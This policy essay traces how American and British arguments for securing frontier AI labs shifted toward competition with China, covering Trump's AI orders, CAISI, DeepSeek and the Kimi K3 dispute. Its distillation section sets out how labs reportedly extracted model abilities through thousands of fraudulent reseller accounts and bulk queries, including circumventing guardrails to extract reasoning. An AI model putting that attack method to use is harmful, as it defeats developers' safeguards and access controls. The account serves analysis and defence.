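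Trump left the October 2024 memorandum in place at first and gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The text that made the competition argument therefore outlasted the one that made the catastrophic-risk argument, at least for a while. This was probably unintended, since the review covered every memorandum regardless of the reasons it gave.

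Three days later, Trump explained the repeal in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He described some existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Dominance is a stronger word than the lead Biden had written of maintaining, but the aim was similar because both presidents measured success by America's position relative to other countries.

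Executive Order 14179 is about two pages long and does not mention theft, weights, insiders or China. It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told them to find and then suspend, revise or rescind anything agencies had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of the new policy. Neither January order replaced the reporting duty.

### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. He said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he makes four main points, none of them about protecting labs: American AI should be the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI should be free of ideological bias, and its growth should favour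 workers.

Later in the speech, Vance accused some authoritarian regimes of having "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their militaries, intelligence services and surveillance, according to the clip transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He then promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*.

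This pledge only partly fits the competition argument. Vance named a danger to people, and "all of our people" presumably included those of the other countries whose officials he was addressing. "Theft and misuse" is nearly the same phrase Anthropic used in July 2023. However, the danger he described arises only when an adversary has the technology. Vance did not name China, but VOA (2025) took him to be warning other countries against the kind of cooperation that China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, had offered at the same summit.

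Vance's best-known line was that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also said that not all safety concerns would be dropped, which Hodges (2025) noted approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The regulations Vance complained about were mostly European rules on online content and personal data. In that speech, at least, he did not dispute that a model could help someone build a weapon.

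### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), his department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been presented as national security measures and promised that they would no longer limit innovators.

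Lutnick said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Biden's memorandum had directed the old institute to test for the same dangers and for harmful behaviour by the models themselves, which Lutnick's examples did not include. He asked CAISI to look for covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

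The new duties concern rivalry with other countries. CAISI would compare American and adversary AI systems and assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would also represent the United States against "burdensome" foreign regulation and help secure American dominance of AI standards. Nothing in the statement concerns the theft of model weights, although CAISI's work on the security of AI systems could include it.

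In an opinion article, Paulo Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The trade publication MeriTalk, however, reported that Lutnick had indicated the department would not abandon safety concerns. The duties support both readings, because Lutnick kept the tests for weapons and added the competition work.

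### How the Action Plan would protect AI companies

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The White House's web page for the plan describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance". The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals and interprets the plan as a way to win the race against China and other rivals. The plan devotes two sentences and one recommended action to securing labs.

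The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes a section titled "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". In it, the Trump administration wrote that maintaining American leadership requires the government to work with industry to balance the spread of advanced AI against national security. It added that the government must address security risks to "American AI companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems". It recommended that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their work. This approach differs from Biden's 2023 reporting duty.

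| Question | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What harm do the authors fear? | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Loss of American leadership, and unspecified harm to national security |
| From whom? | "Sophisticated threats" | Hackers, insiders and "others" |
| To which asset? | The weights and training of dangerous models | Companies, talent, intellectual property and systems |
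| What do they ask for? | Companies report their security to the government | Agencies help companies protect themselves |
| Whom would it protect? | The public | American AI companies and the country's lead |

The harm is the least certain entry for the plan. The passage mentions no benefit except leadership and does not refer to weapons. The plan's introduction does call for keeping malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technologies, but it does not explain what that misuse might be or connect it with the security of any particular model.

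The passage doesn't mention China either, though the plan does so openly elsewhere. It calls for CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and it has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The passage lists hackers and insiders as the attackers labs face, as the White House commitments of July 2023 did. It is less specific about foreign states than Biden's memorandum, which listed the methods they use. The law firm Steptoe read the passage alongside recent criminal charges over alleged theft.

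The list of assets is broader and vaguer than in 2023. Intellectual property could cover weights and methods, and perhaps a model's outputs. Talent is new to the list, but the plan does not specify what threatens it. A rival might recruit researchers, use them as spies or threaten their families, and each threat requires a different defence. The plan also drops the danger test that determined which models the 2023 duty covered. Under that test, Model B, the dangerous one in the earlier example, came first. Under the plan, an agency could help Model A's developer just as readily.

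The largest practical difference is that Biden required companies to report to the government, while under Trump's plan the government offers companies help. Officials worried about a catastrophe can now only ask whether the developer of a model that helps with biological weapons could stop a criminal gang from stealing it. Officials worried about China lose just as much, because they cannot tell how safe the American lead is without knowing how well each lab protects it.

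The competition argument therefore gives no reason to end the reporting duty. The administration said in the plan that it objected to Biden's order because the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That objection doesn't depend on whom labs should fear, and a government worried only about terrorists could share it.

The plan's position on open-weight models also shows how the administration ranked its aims. The plan encouraged companies to publish these models because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Developers still decided whether to publish, as they had under the 2023 commitments, and the plan made no exception for models with dangerous abilities. That omission matters as much to anyone worried about mass harm as it did in 2023. A supporter of the competition argument might accept it if the influence gained from foreign users outweighs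 the help that published models give Chinese labs.

The plan's strictest security language concerns data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. Because these agencies will use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data, the data centres must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. The plan calls for new technical standards to achieve this. A company's models would be better protected in such a data centre, but the plan does not apply the standard to the places where companies train their models.

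### What stayed the same

The administration kept much of the government's work on catastrophic risk. It wrote in the plan that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It asked CAISI to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. It also wanted research into how models work and how to control them, partly because the military cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

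America's AI Action Plan gave an unusual reason for testing American models. It argued that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in its models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This assumes that dangerous abilities will spread even without theft. If that is right, protecting the weights only delays the spread, and the plan did not argue that labs need better security to gain that time. It covered testing and the protection of companies separately, much as Biden's memorandum had in 2024.

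The administration was willing to impose rules in biology. To stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen, the plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary assurances. For companies training models that could help design such a pathogen, the plan asked only for voluntary cooperation.

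Cooperation with the labs also continued. Under Biden, the institute had signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models and a chance to suggest improvements before release, according to the news report *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. On 25 September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presented CAISI's work with the two companies as a task Trump had given it through the Action Plan. But it also said that CAISI had been helping American developers in this area for the past year, which puts the start around September 2024, when Biden was president and CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute.

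The reason for this work changed after it had begun. CAISI and its British counterpart had found security problems in the companies' AI systems and improved ways of measuring AI security. This is useful, but narrower than what the Action Plan promised. NIST did not mention protecting weights, vetting staff or defending a lab's network against a foreign intelligence service.

### The British renaming

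Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute without a change of government. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. His Labour government had been in office since July 2024.

According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

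In the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle went further than Lutnick later would, repeating a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He said the country must not ignore this warning. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) justified the new focus by pointing to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security.

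eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's original mandate. Kyle's own account is more convincing on the point that matters here, because the dangers he listed belong to the catastrophic-risk argument. None of his three texts mentions China. The nearest he came to the competition argument was a closing appeal in the written statement for democracies to "maintain our leadership in AI". He also told the institute to test models wherever they came from, and praised American companies for leading the way on security. That was a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, so he may have had Chinese models in mind, but he did not say so.

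Britain therefore shows that a government can drop the word "safety" and keep the reasons behind it, so Lutnick's renaming of the American institute is, by itself, poor evidence that American reasons had changed. The new duties on international competition that he gave the institute are better evidence, and Kyle gave the British institute no equivalent duties.

The comparison with Britain has limits. Kyle spoke days after Vance, and when he disclaimed any interest in bias or free speech, he was answering a complaint that the Trump administration was making loudly. If he chose the name partly to please Washington, the American change of government helped cause the British renaming, so the renaming is not evidence against that change's influence. His texts are also about testing models, so they contain no equivalent of the American passage on protecting companies.

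### How much the new government explains

The change of government best explains the wording. Trump and his officials made dominance the official goal, treated "safety" as a cover for regulation and censorship, and gave the government's main AI testing body a role in international competition. But their objection to "safety" was narrower than this suggests. In the Action Plan, the administration directed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but not weapons.

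The change of government explains much less about why officials wanted to protect labs. Biden's memorandum had already given protecting the American lead in AI as the reason, in more detail than Trump's plan. Biden had also tried to protect that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes Biden's January 2025 framework for controlling access to computing power worldwide as the culmination of that effort. Trump rescinded the framework and promoted sales of American AI abroad. His government talked more about winning, but it was less restrictive about access to computing power.

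The change of government ended Biden's combination of the two arguments. By the end of his term, the competition argument justified protecting weights, and the catastrophic-risk argument determined which developers had to report on their security. A Democratic successor would probably have kept both. Trump kept the tests for dangerous abilities but dropped the reporting duty that connected them with lab security. He cited the burden of regulation rather than competition or catastrophic risk.

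It is difficult to attribute everything that followed to the administration, because DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. R1 probably had little influence on the order on dominance, which came only three days later, but it could have influenced Vance's speech, CAISI's new duties and the Action Plan.

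## What changed after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to CTech's *A profound threat*, R1 was comparable in ability to leading American firms' models and cost far less to develop. The press widely quoted a training cost of $5.6 million, about 7% of RAND's figure for GPT-4.

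R1's effect on the competition argument depended on how DeepSeek had made it. If a Chinese lab could match American models cheaply through its own work, better security at American labs would do little to preserve the lead, but if it had copied those models, security mattered more than before. American companies and officials mostly concluded that DeepSeek had copied them, and have argued since about how much.

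### From a breach of terms to theft

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and that R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" like those of OpenAI's models. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, because the web is full of text ChatGPT wrote and any lab that trains on web pages will absorb some of it. The claim about guardrails is stronger evidence, but it depends on OpenAI's own records.

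OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, so the company was alleging a breach of contract. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a bipartisan report published on 16 April by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, went further and described theft, finding it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, "stealing from leading U.S. AI models". The committee's press release that day, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), left out "highly likely" and presented the unlawful training as something the report had revealed.

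Copying was one of the committee's four findings. The others were that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China, that the model censored its answers, and that the company appeared to use restricted American chips. In its summary, the committee recommended tighter export controls, action on the risks of Chinese models and preparation for surprises in advanced AI, but not better security at American labs. It also quoted an unnamed American AI executive who said the country's lead was closer to three months than 18. A lead that short would weaken the competition argument, which justifies spending on security by the size of the lead.

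DeepSeek was linked to lab security three weeks later, at a House Judiciary Committee hearing on 7 May. According to The Washington Times (2025), the committee was considering how to stop spies from taking model weights, and the Republican congressman Darrell Issa cited DeepSeek as an example of Chinese theft. The China committee, however, had accused DeepSeek of copying outputs, not weights. Nicholas Andersen, a former Trump administration cyber official, suggested treating AI companies as critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic had in 2023.

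### How unauthorised distillation works

Google researchers developed the original distillation technique in 2015 to make small models from large ones. The small model, or student, learns to match the probabilities that the large one, the teacher, gives to each possible next word. Suppose the teacher continues "The price" with "rose" 70% of the time, "fell" 20% and "held" 10%. Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities are close to these. A paying customer usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so a student trained on those answers gets less information from each example. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that "synthetic data" is a better term for this newer practice.

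Companies routinely distil their own models, and Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the four steps of distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms.

1. The copying lab gets access. Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China, so the labs went to resellers who run large numbers of fraudulent accounts and hide where requests come from. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.
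2. The lab sends queries about the skill it wants. Any one of them looks harmless, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain every step. The lab sends tens of thousands of variations.
3. It collects the outputs. These include answers, but also new practice tasks and grades for other answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out, which produced worked reasoning in bulk.
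4. It trains its own model. The student can imitate the answers directly, or it can attempt the practice tasks while the training process rewards good attempts. This second method is reinforcement learning.

A lab can distil a competitor's model without access to its weights, by training on the answers the developer sends to customers. Distillation would therefore still be possible if the developer kept the weights in a data centre that met SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Those levels rank attackers by how much they can spend on breaking in, whereas a lab that distils a model gets the answers as a customer.

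A developer can defend against distillation by verifying who its customers are, looking for coordinated patterns across accounts and sharing what it finds with other companies. It has to examine many accounts together because the campaigns Anthropic reported averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. Stricter checks also catch honest customers. A developer could stop distillation completely by not selling access to a model, but it would lose the income.

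Distillation gives a rival less than stealing the weights would. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation lets a lab speed up or skip some phases of development but cannot be used to "steal" a model wholesale (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The lab still needs its own base model, engineers and chips. Someone who steals the weights gets every ability the model has, including any that a lab distilling it would not think to query.

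### The evidence from February to April 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges and Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, whose model had started the dispute, was responsible for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, so they don't measure how much DeepSeek took from OpenAI.

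Anthropic attributed the campaigns through internet addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Outsiders can't check these attributions without Anthropic's logs. A lab can start losing its lead soon after releasing a model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

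Anthropic objected to distillation on grounds of both safety and competition with China. It warned that distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the danger would grow if labs published the models. It also complained that distillation let labs under Chinese Communist Party control close the lead that chip controls were meant to protect. The warning about safeguards is plausible, but whether a distilled model refuses dangerous requests depends on how the copying lab chooses to train it.

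In April the House Select Committee on the CCP published a second report, with parts on "What China Can Buy" and "What China Must Steal". It repeated Anthropic's figures and added OpenAI's statement that the adversarial distillation it saw appeared to come mostly from China and occasionally from Russia. It also cited Google, which had found one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models.

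The committee itself described the market for resold access to American models. Programmers had made roughly 11,000 modified copies of two public code repositories for rerouting requests to these models. CloseAI, a reseller, advertised distillation as a use of its service and counted Alibaba, Tencent and Peking University among its customers. Another, Chatfire, supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million of usage a day. Much of this trade serves people who just want to use Claude or ChatGPT, so its size is a poor measure of how much distillation occurs.

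The committee concluded that every prompt and answer was accessible to bodies answerable to the Chinese state, because the traffic ran over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. This overstates the evidence, since encryption normally hides a message's contents from the network that carries it. The state could still demand records from the resellers, however.

The committee explained that it used "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" and that existing law did not always clearly cover some of the conduct. It wanted Congress to treat distillation as industrial espionage. Of its eight sets of recommendations, seven concerned chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services or export penalties, and none would have required labs to guard their weights better.

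A witness raised that omission at the committee's hearing on 16 April, when the Democrat Ro Khanna asked whether distillation was the most serious way for China to acquire advanced models illicitly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called it a major issue but ranked access to computing power alongside it. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute pointed to the models' weights, which he said the United States could not protect if the Chinese Communist Party chose to take them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, 2026).

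A week later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made a similar accusation in a White House memo. As quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he accused foreign entities of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract the abilities of American models. Like Anthropic, he worried about lost safeguards, but he meant the protections that kept a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which he said distillation could strip out, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander". The embassy had called the committee's 2025 claims "groundless".

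### The dispute over Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, then the largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It topped a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 22 July Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build K3. He described an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*), and said Moonshot had also acquired restricted Nvidia servers. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the copying "a heist".

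Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts called the charge "political" or "reckless" and said Kratsios had offered no evidence. They pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable was publicly released on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

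Xian's arithmetic is less convincing than it looks. Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. A lab can also add distilled examples late in training, after the model has finished most of its training on general text. Given the timing, Fable is unlikely to have been the main source of K3's abilities, but Moonshot could still have used it to improve a nearly finished model.

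Users reported that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and tests by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt supported this. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a later experiment on K3, looked for a separate Claude-like character that a prompt could bring out and found none. On the experiment's safety questions, K3's default behaviour matched Claude's, as did the behaviour of Western frontier models. The test was small, but it suggests that a lab accused of distillation can still produce a model with safeguards. Because K3 is open, however, others can remove those safeguards.

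The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities was in line with the earlier trend among Chinese models. A sudden jump from access to Fable should have put the score above that trend. But the trend may itself include years of distillation, so the score can't show what Chinese labs would have achieved without it.

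### How much distillation explains

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the largest claim so far in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also listed the American models they said each company had copied, with 18 for Moonshot, including Fable 5.

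The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the cost of the data the company had obtained through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If DeepSeek's training data did come from American models, the low figure is partly misleading, because OpenAI and others had paid to develop those models.

The agencies thought the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. The competition argument treats Chinese intelligence services as the main threat to labs, but the companies in the advisory behaved like aggressive commercial rivals, and defending against them may be quite different from defending against a spy agency. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development in AI. Beijing has credited its progress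 to domestic research, investment and international cooperation.

Independent writers give distillation a smaller role than the agencies do. Toner accepted that the evidence for it was strong, but thought it unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary" reason Chinese labs keep up. She pointed to capable Chinese scientists and to other ways of acquiring American secrets. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on a researcher's blog, argues that answers from frontier models help a lab start training a model to reason, but that losing them would not hamper Chinese labs much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the loss would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

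The agencies have evidence that these writers lack, including whatever the companies and intelligence services gave them. But the public evidence is mostly a count of queries, which doesn't measure the ability gained. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens, while Toner says the text used to train a frontier model runs to several trillion words, so the copied data is tiny by volume. It may still be valuable, since a model can learn more from a worked solution to a hard problem than from a great many ordinary web pages. The best test would compare two versions of the same model, trained with and without the distilled data, and only the Chinese labs could run it.

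Distillation may also become harder to trace to American companies. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects labs to use open-weight models more as teachers, since anyone can download and modify them. A Chinese lab that distilled another Chinese lab's open model would not break any American company's terms, even if that model had been distilled from Claude.

### What thieves are known to have taken

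More cases of distillation than of theft are publicly known, partly because developers' own servers log distillation. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and stole information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner listed both thefts for the Senate and did not attribute either to China.

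The clearest case involving China is Linwei Ding's. Ding is the Google engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner had cited in 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft, the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage. He had taken more than 1,000 files while secretly serving as chief technology officer of an AI start-up in China. Much of the material concerned Google's own AI chips and the supercomputers built from them. Toner notes that chip designs are of limited use to a thief who can't get the chips made in a leading factory, and almost all such factories belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

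| What someone takes | What the taker gains | Publicly known case | Defence that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Training examples for another model | Anthropic's account of three Chinese labs, 2026 | Customer checks and detection of query patterns |
| Weights | The complete model | No confirmed theft as of December 2025, though some leaks | Isolated networks and few people with access |
| Methods | A way to train better models | Break-in at OpenAI, 2023 | Control of documents and messages, staff vetting |
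| Training data | Material for the taker's own models | Mercor, 2026 | Security at suppliers |
| Chip and data centre designs | Better hardware, if a factory can make it | Ding, convicted in 2026 | Monitoring of insiders |

Ding's case is good evidence that labs need insider-threat programmes, which the White House had already asked companies to run in July 2023. It doesn't show that China has stolen a frontier model, and it is unrelated to DeepSeek, since he copied the files in 2022 and 2023. Gladstone AI, a private firm that investigated the labs' security, interviewed researchers, executives and intelligence officers and judged that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. This may be right, since successful spies try not to leave public evidence, but the judgement depends on what Gladstone's interviewees said.

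### What DeepSeek added to the argument

Aschenbrenner's essays and Biden's October 2024 memorandum had both made the competition argument before DeepSeek released R1. R1 was a product from a named Chinese company that millions of people could try, and it seemed to show the US lead shrinking. Officials had mostly spoken of unnamed adversaries who might steal a model, but after R1, members of Congress from both parties could blame a specific company.

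R1 also drew attention to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which Washington had hardly discussed until then. But six months later, the passage on protecting AI companies in the Trump administration's Action Plan mentioned hackers and insiders but not customers who copy models this way. Kratsios's memo followed nine months after the plan, and about two months after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published their complaints. This timing suggests that the companies' disclosures in February 2026 did at least as much as R1 to make distillation a White House concern.

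DeepSeek is a surprisingly weak reason to secure weights. It was accused of obtaining American models' abilities without stealing their weights. If that is true, tighter security around the weights would not have stopped it. If DeepSeek did most of the work itself, as sceptics believe Chinese labs generally do, theft mattered even less to its success. R1 and K3 also weaken the catastrophic-risk case for securing weights, because anyone can download both models and get their abilities without stealing anything.

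DeepSeek can still support the case for weight security if blocking distillation would make theft more likely. Chinese labs shut out by American companies would lose a cheap source of help and have more reason to steal, just as Matheny argued that chip controls make theft more attractive. Rivals would also have more reason to steal models that companies keep from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos because hackers could use it to find flaws in critical systems, as the Democratic congressman André Carson reminded witnesses at the China committee's hearing. A rival can't distill a model it can't query, so the weights become the obvious target. This argument is reasonable, but it is a prediction about what Chinese labs or spies would do next, and DeepSeek's conduct in 2025 is only indirect evidence for it.

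## How companies and advocates came to argue from China

Three months before Biden signed the October 2024 memorandum, OpenAI's chief executive was asking Washington to protect the American lead in AI. This suggests a third explanation for why the case for securing AI labs changed, besides the new administration and DeepSeek. Companies and advocates may have chosen the competition argument because it persuades officials.

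People could argue from China for several reasons, and they may believe the argument even if they chose it for its effect. Some may have come to think that Chinese theft is the larger danger. A safety group may still fear mass harm most but talk about China because officials will listen. A company may want something else, such as power plants or relief from state laws, and find that officials grant it more readily when the request mentions China.

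In most cases these motives can only be inferred, but each leaves different evidence. A group that is adapting to its audience changes how it opens its case but asks for much the same measures. A company that uses the argument to get other things raises China alongside requests that have little to do with theft. A sincere change of view is the hardest to detect, because the best evidence is what people say in private or keep saying when doing so hurts their interests. American lobbying disclosures help little, since firms must list the issues and agencies they lobbied but not the arguments they made.

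### Altman's article of July 2024

In a Washington Post article on 25 July 2024, Sam Altman described two futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits, and in the other, authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (Ma, 2024). He cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and warned that an authoritarian government that led in AI could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons.

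Altman made four requests, which Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes at length. He put security first, asking companies and the government to work together to stop hackers from stealing "key intellectual property such as model weights and AI training data", but he did not propose a required level of security for labs. He also wanted many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, and a global body for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The companies' July 2023 commitments had already described weights as intellectual property, but Altman connected that property with a contest between political systems.

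He told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever became president, and that AI was much more a national issue than a party one. An argument about China suited both candidates, not only Trump.

Critics suspected that Altman wanted other things. In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, GZERO Media noticed an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for safety rules, complained in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that his agenda focused on getting more government money and contained no concrete safety proposals. The complaint is a little unfair, because RAND had recommended protecting model weights two months earlier partly for the public's safety. Still, Altman did not specify any measure for protecting them.

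The closest thing to direct evidence of a strategy dates from 2017. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites the New Yorker's finding that Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One of the officials came to see the warning as only "a sales pitch". This is one official's judgement, reported second-hand, and it concerns funding, not lab security. The episode does show that Altman was arguing from China well before 2024, but repeating the claim for seven years could reflect either sincere belief or a sales strategy.

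OpenAI also had reasons to worry about theft. An attacker had broken into its internal messages in 2023. A few weeks before the article, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, who had warned about Chinese theft of AI models while he ran the NSA, to its board's safety and security committee. He brought both expertise and credibility in Washington, so the appointment could equally have been motivated by sincere concern about theft or by strategy.

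### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

Early in 2025, the White House science office invited public comments for Trump's Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March with a 15-page submission that opens by quoting Trump's order on AI dominance. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that DeepSeek had shown that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found that every proposal invoked it.

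OpenAI made five proposals, on state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. Three of them mentioned lab security, but none was devoted to it.

- Under state laws, OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership through which the government would give companies classified intelligence about threats, including "economic espionage by China".
- Under export controls, it suggested that data centres in friendly countries might have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, weight security and staff. It was wary of controls on weights themselves, adding "if any" when it mentioned them.
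- Under government use, it asked for quicker facility clearances, which a company needs for classified work. Its reason was that labs could then build custom models for national security agencies.

None of this would have required US labs to guard their weights better. OpenAI also wanted companies that joined the partnership to receive liability protection and exemption from state rules on "frontier model security". Its example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. In effect, OpenAI used the competition argument to ask for more support while reducing its legal obligations.

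OpenAI's copyright proposal is the clearest case of the China argument being used for a purpose unrelated to theft. American law allows some uses of copyrighted material without permission, under the fair use doctrine, and OpenAI wanted the government to make sure that this covers training. If Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". A secure right to train on other people's work would save OpenAI licence fees and legal trouble whatever China did, though OpenAI may well be right that Chinese labs will ignore foreign copyright.

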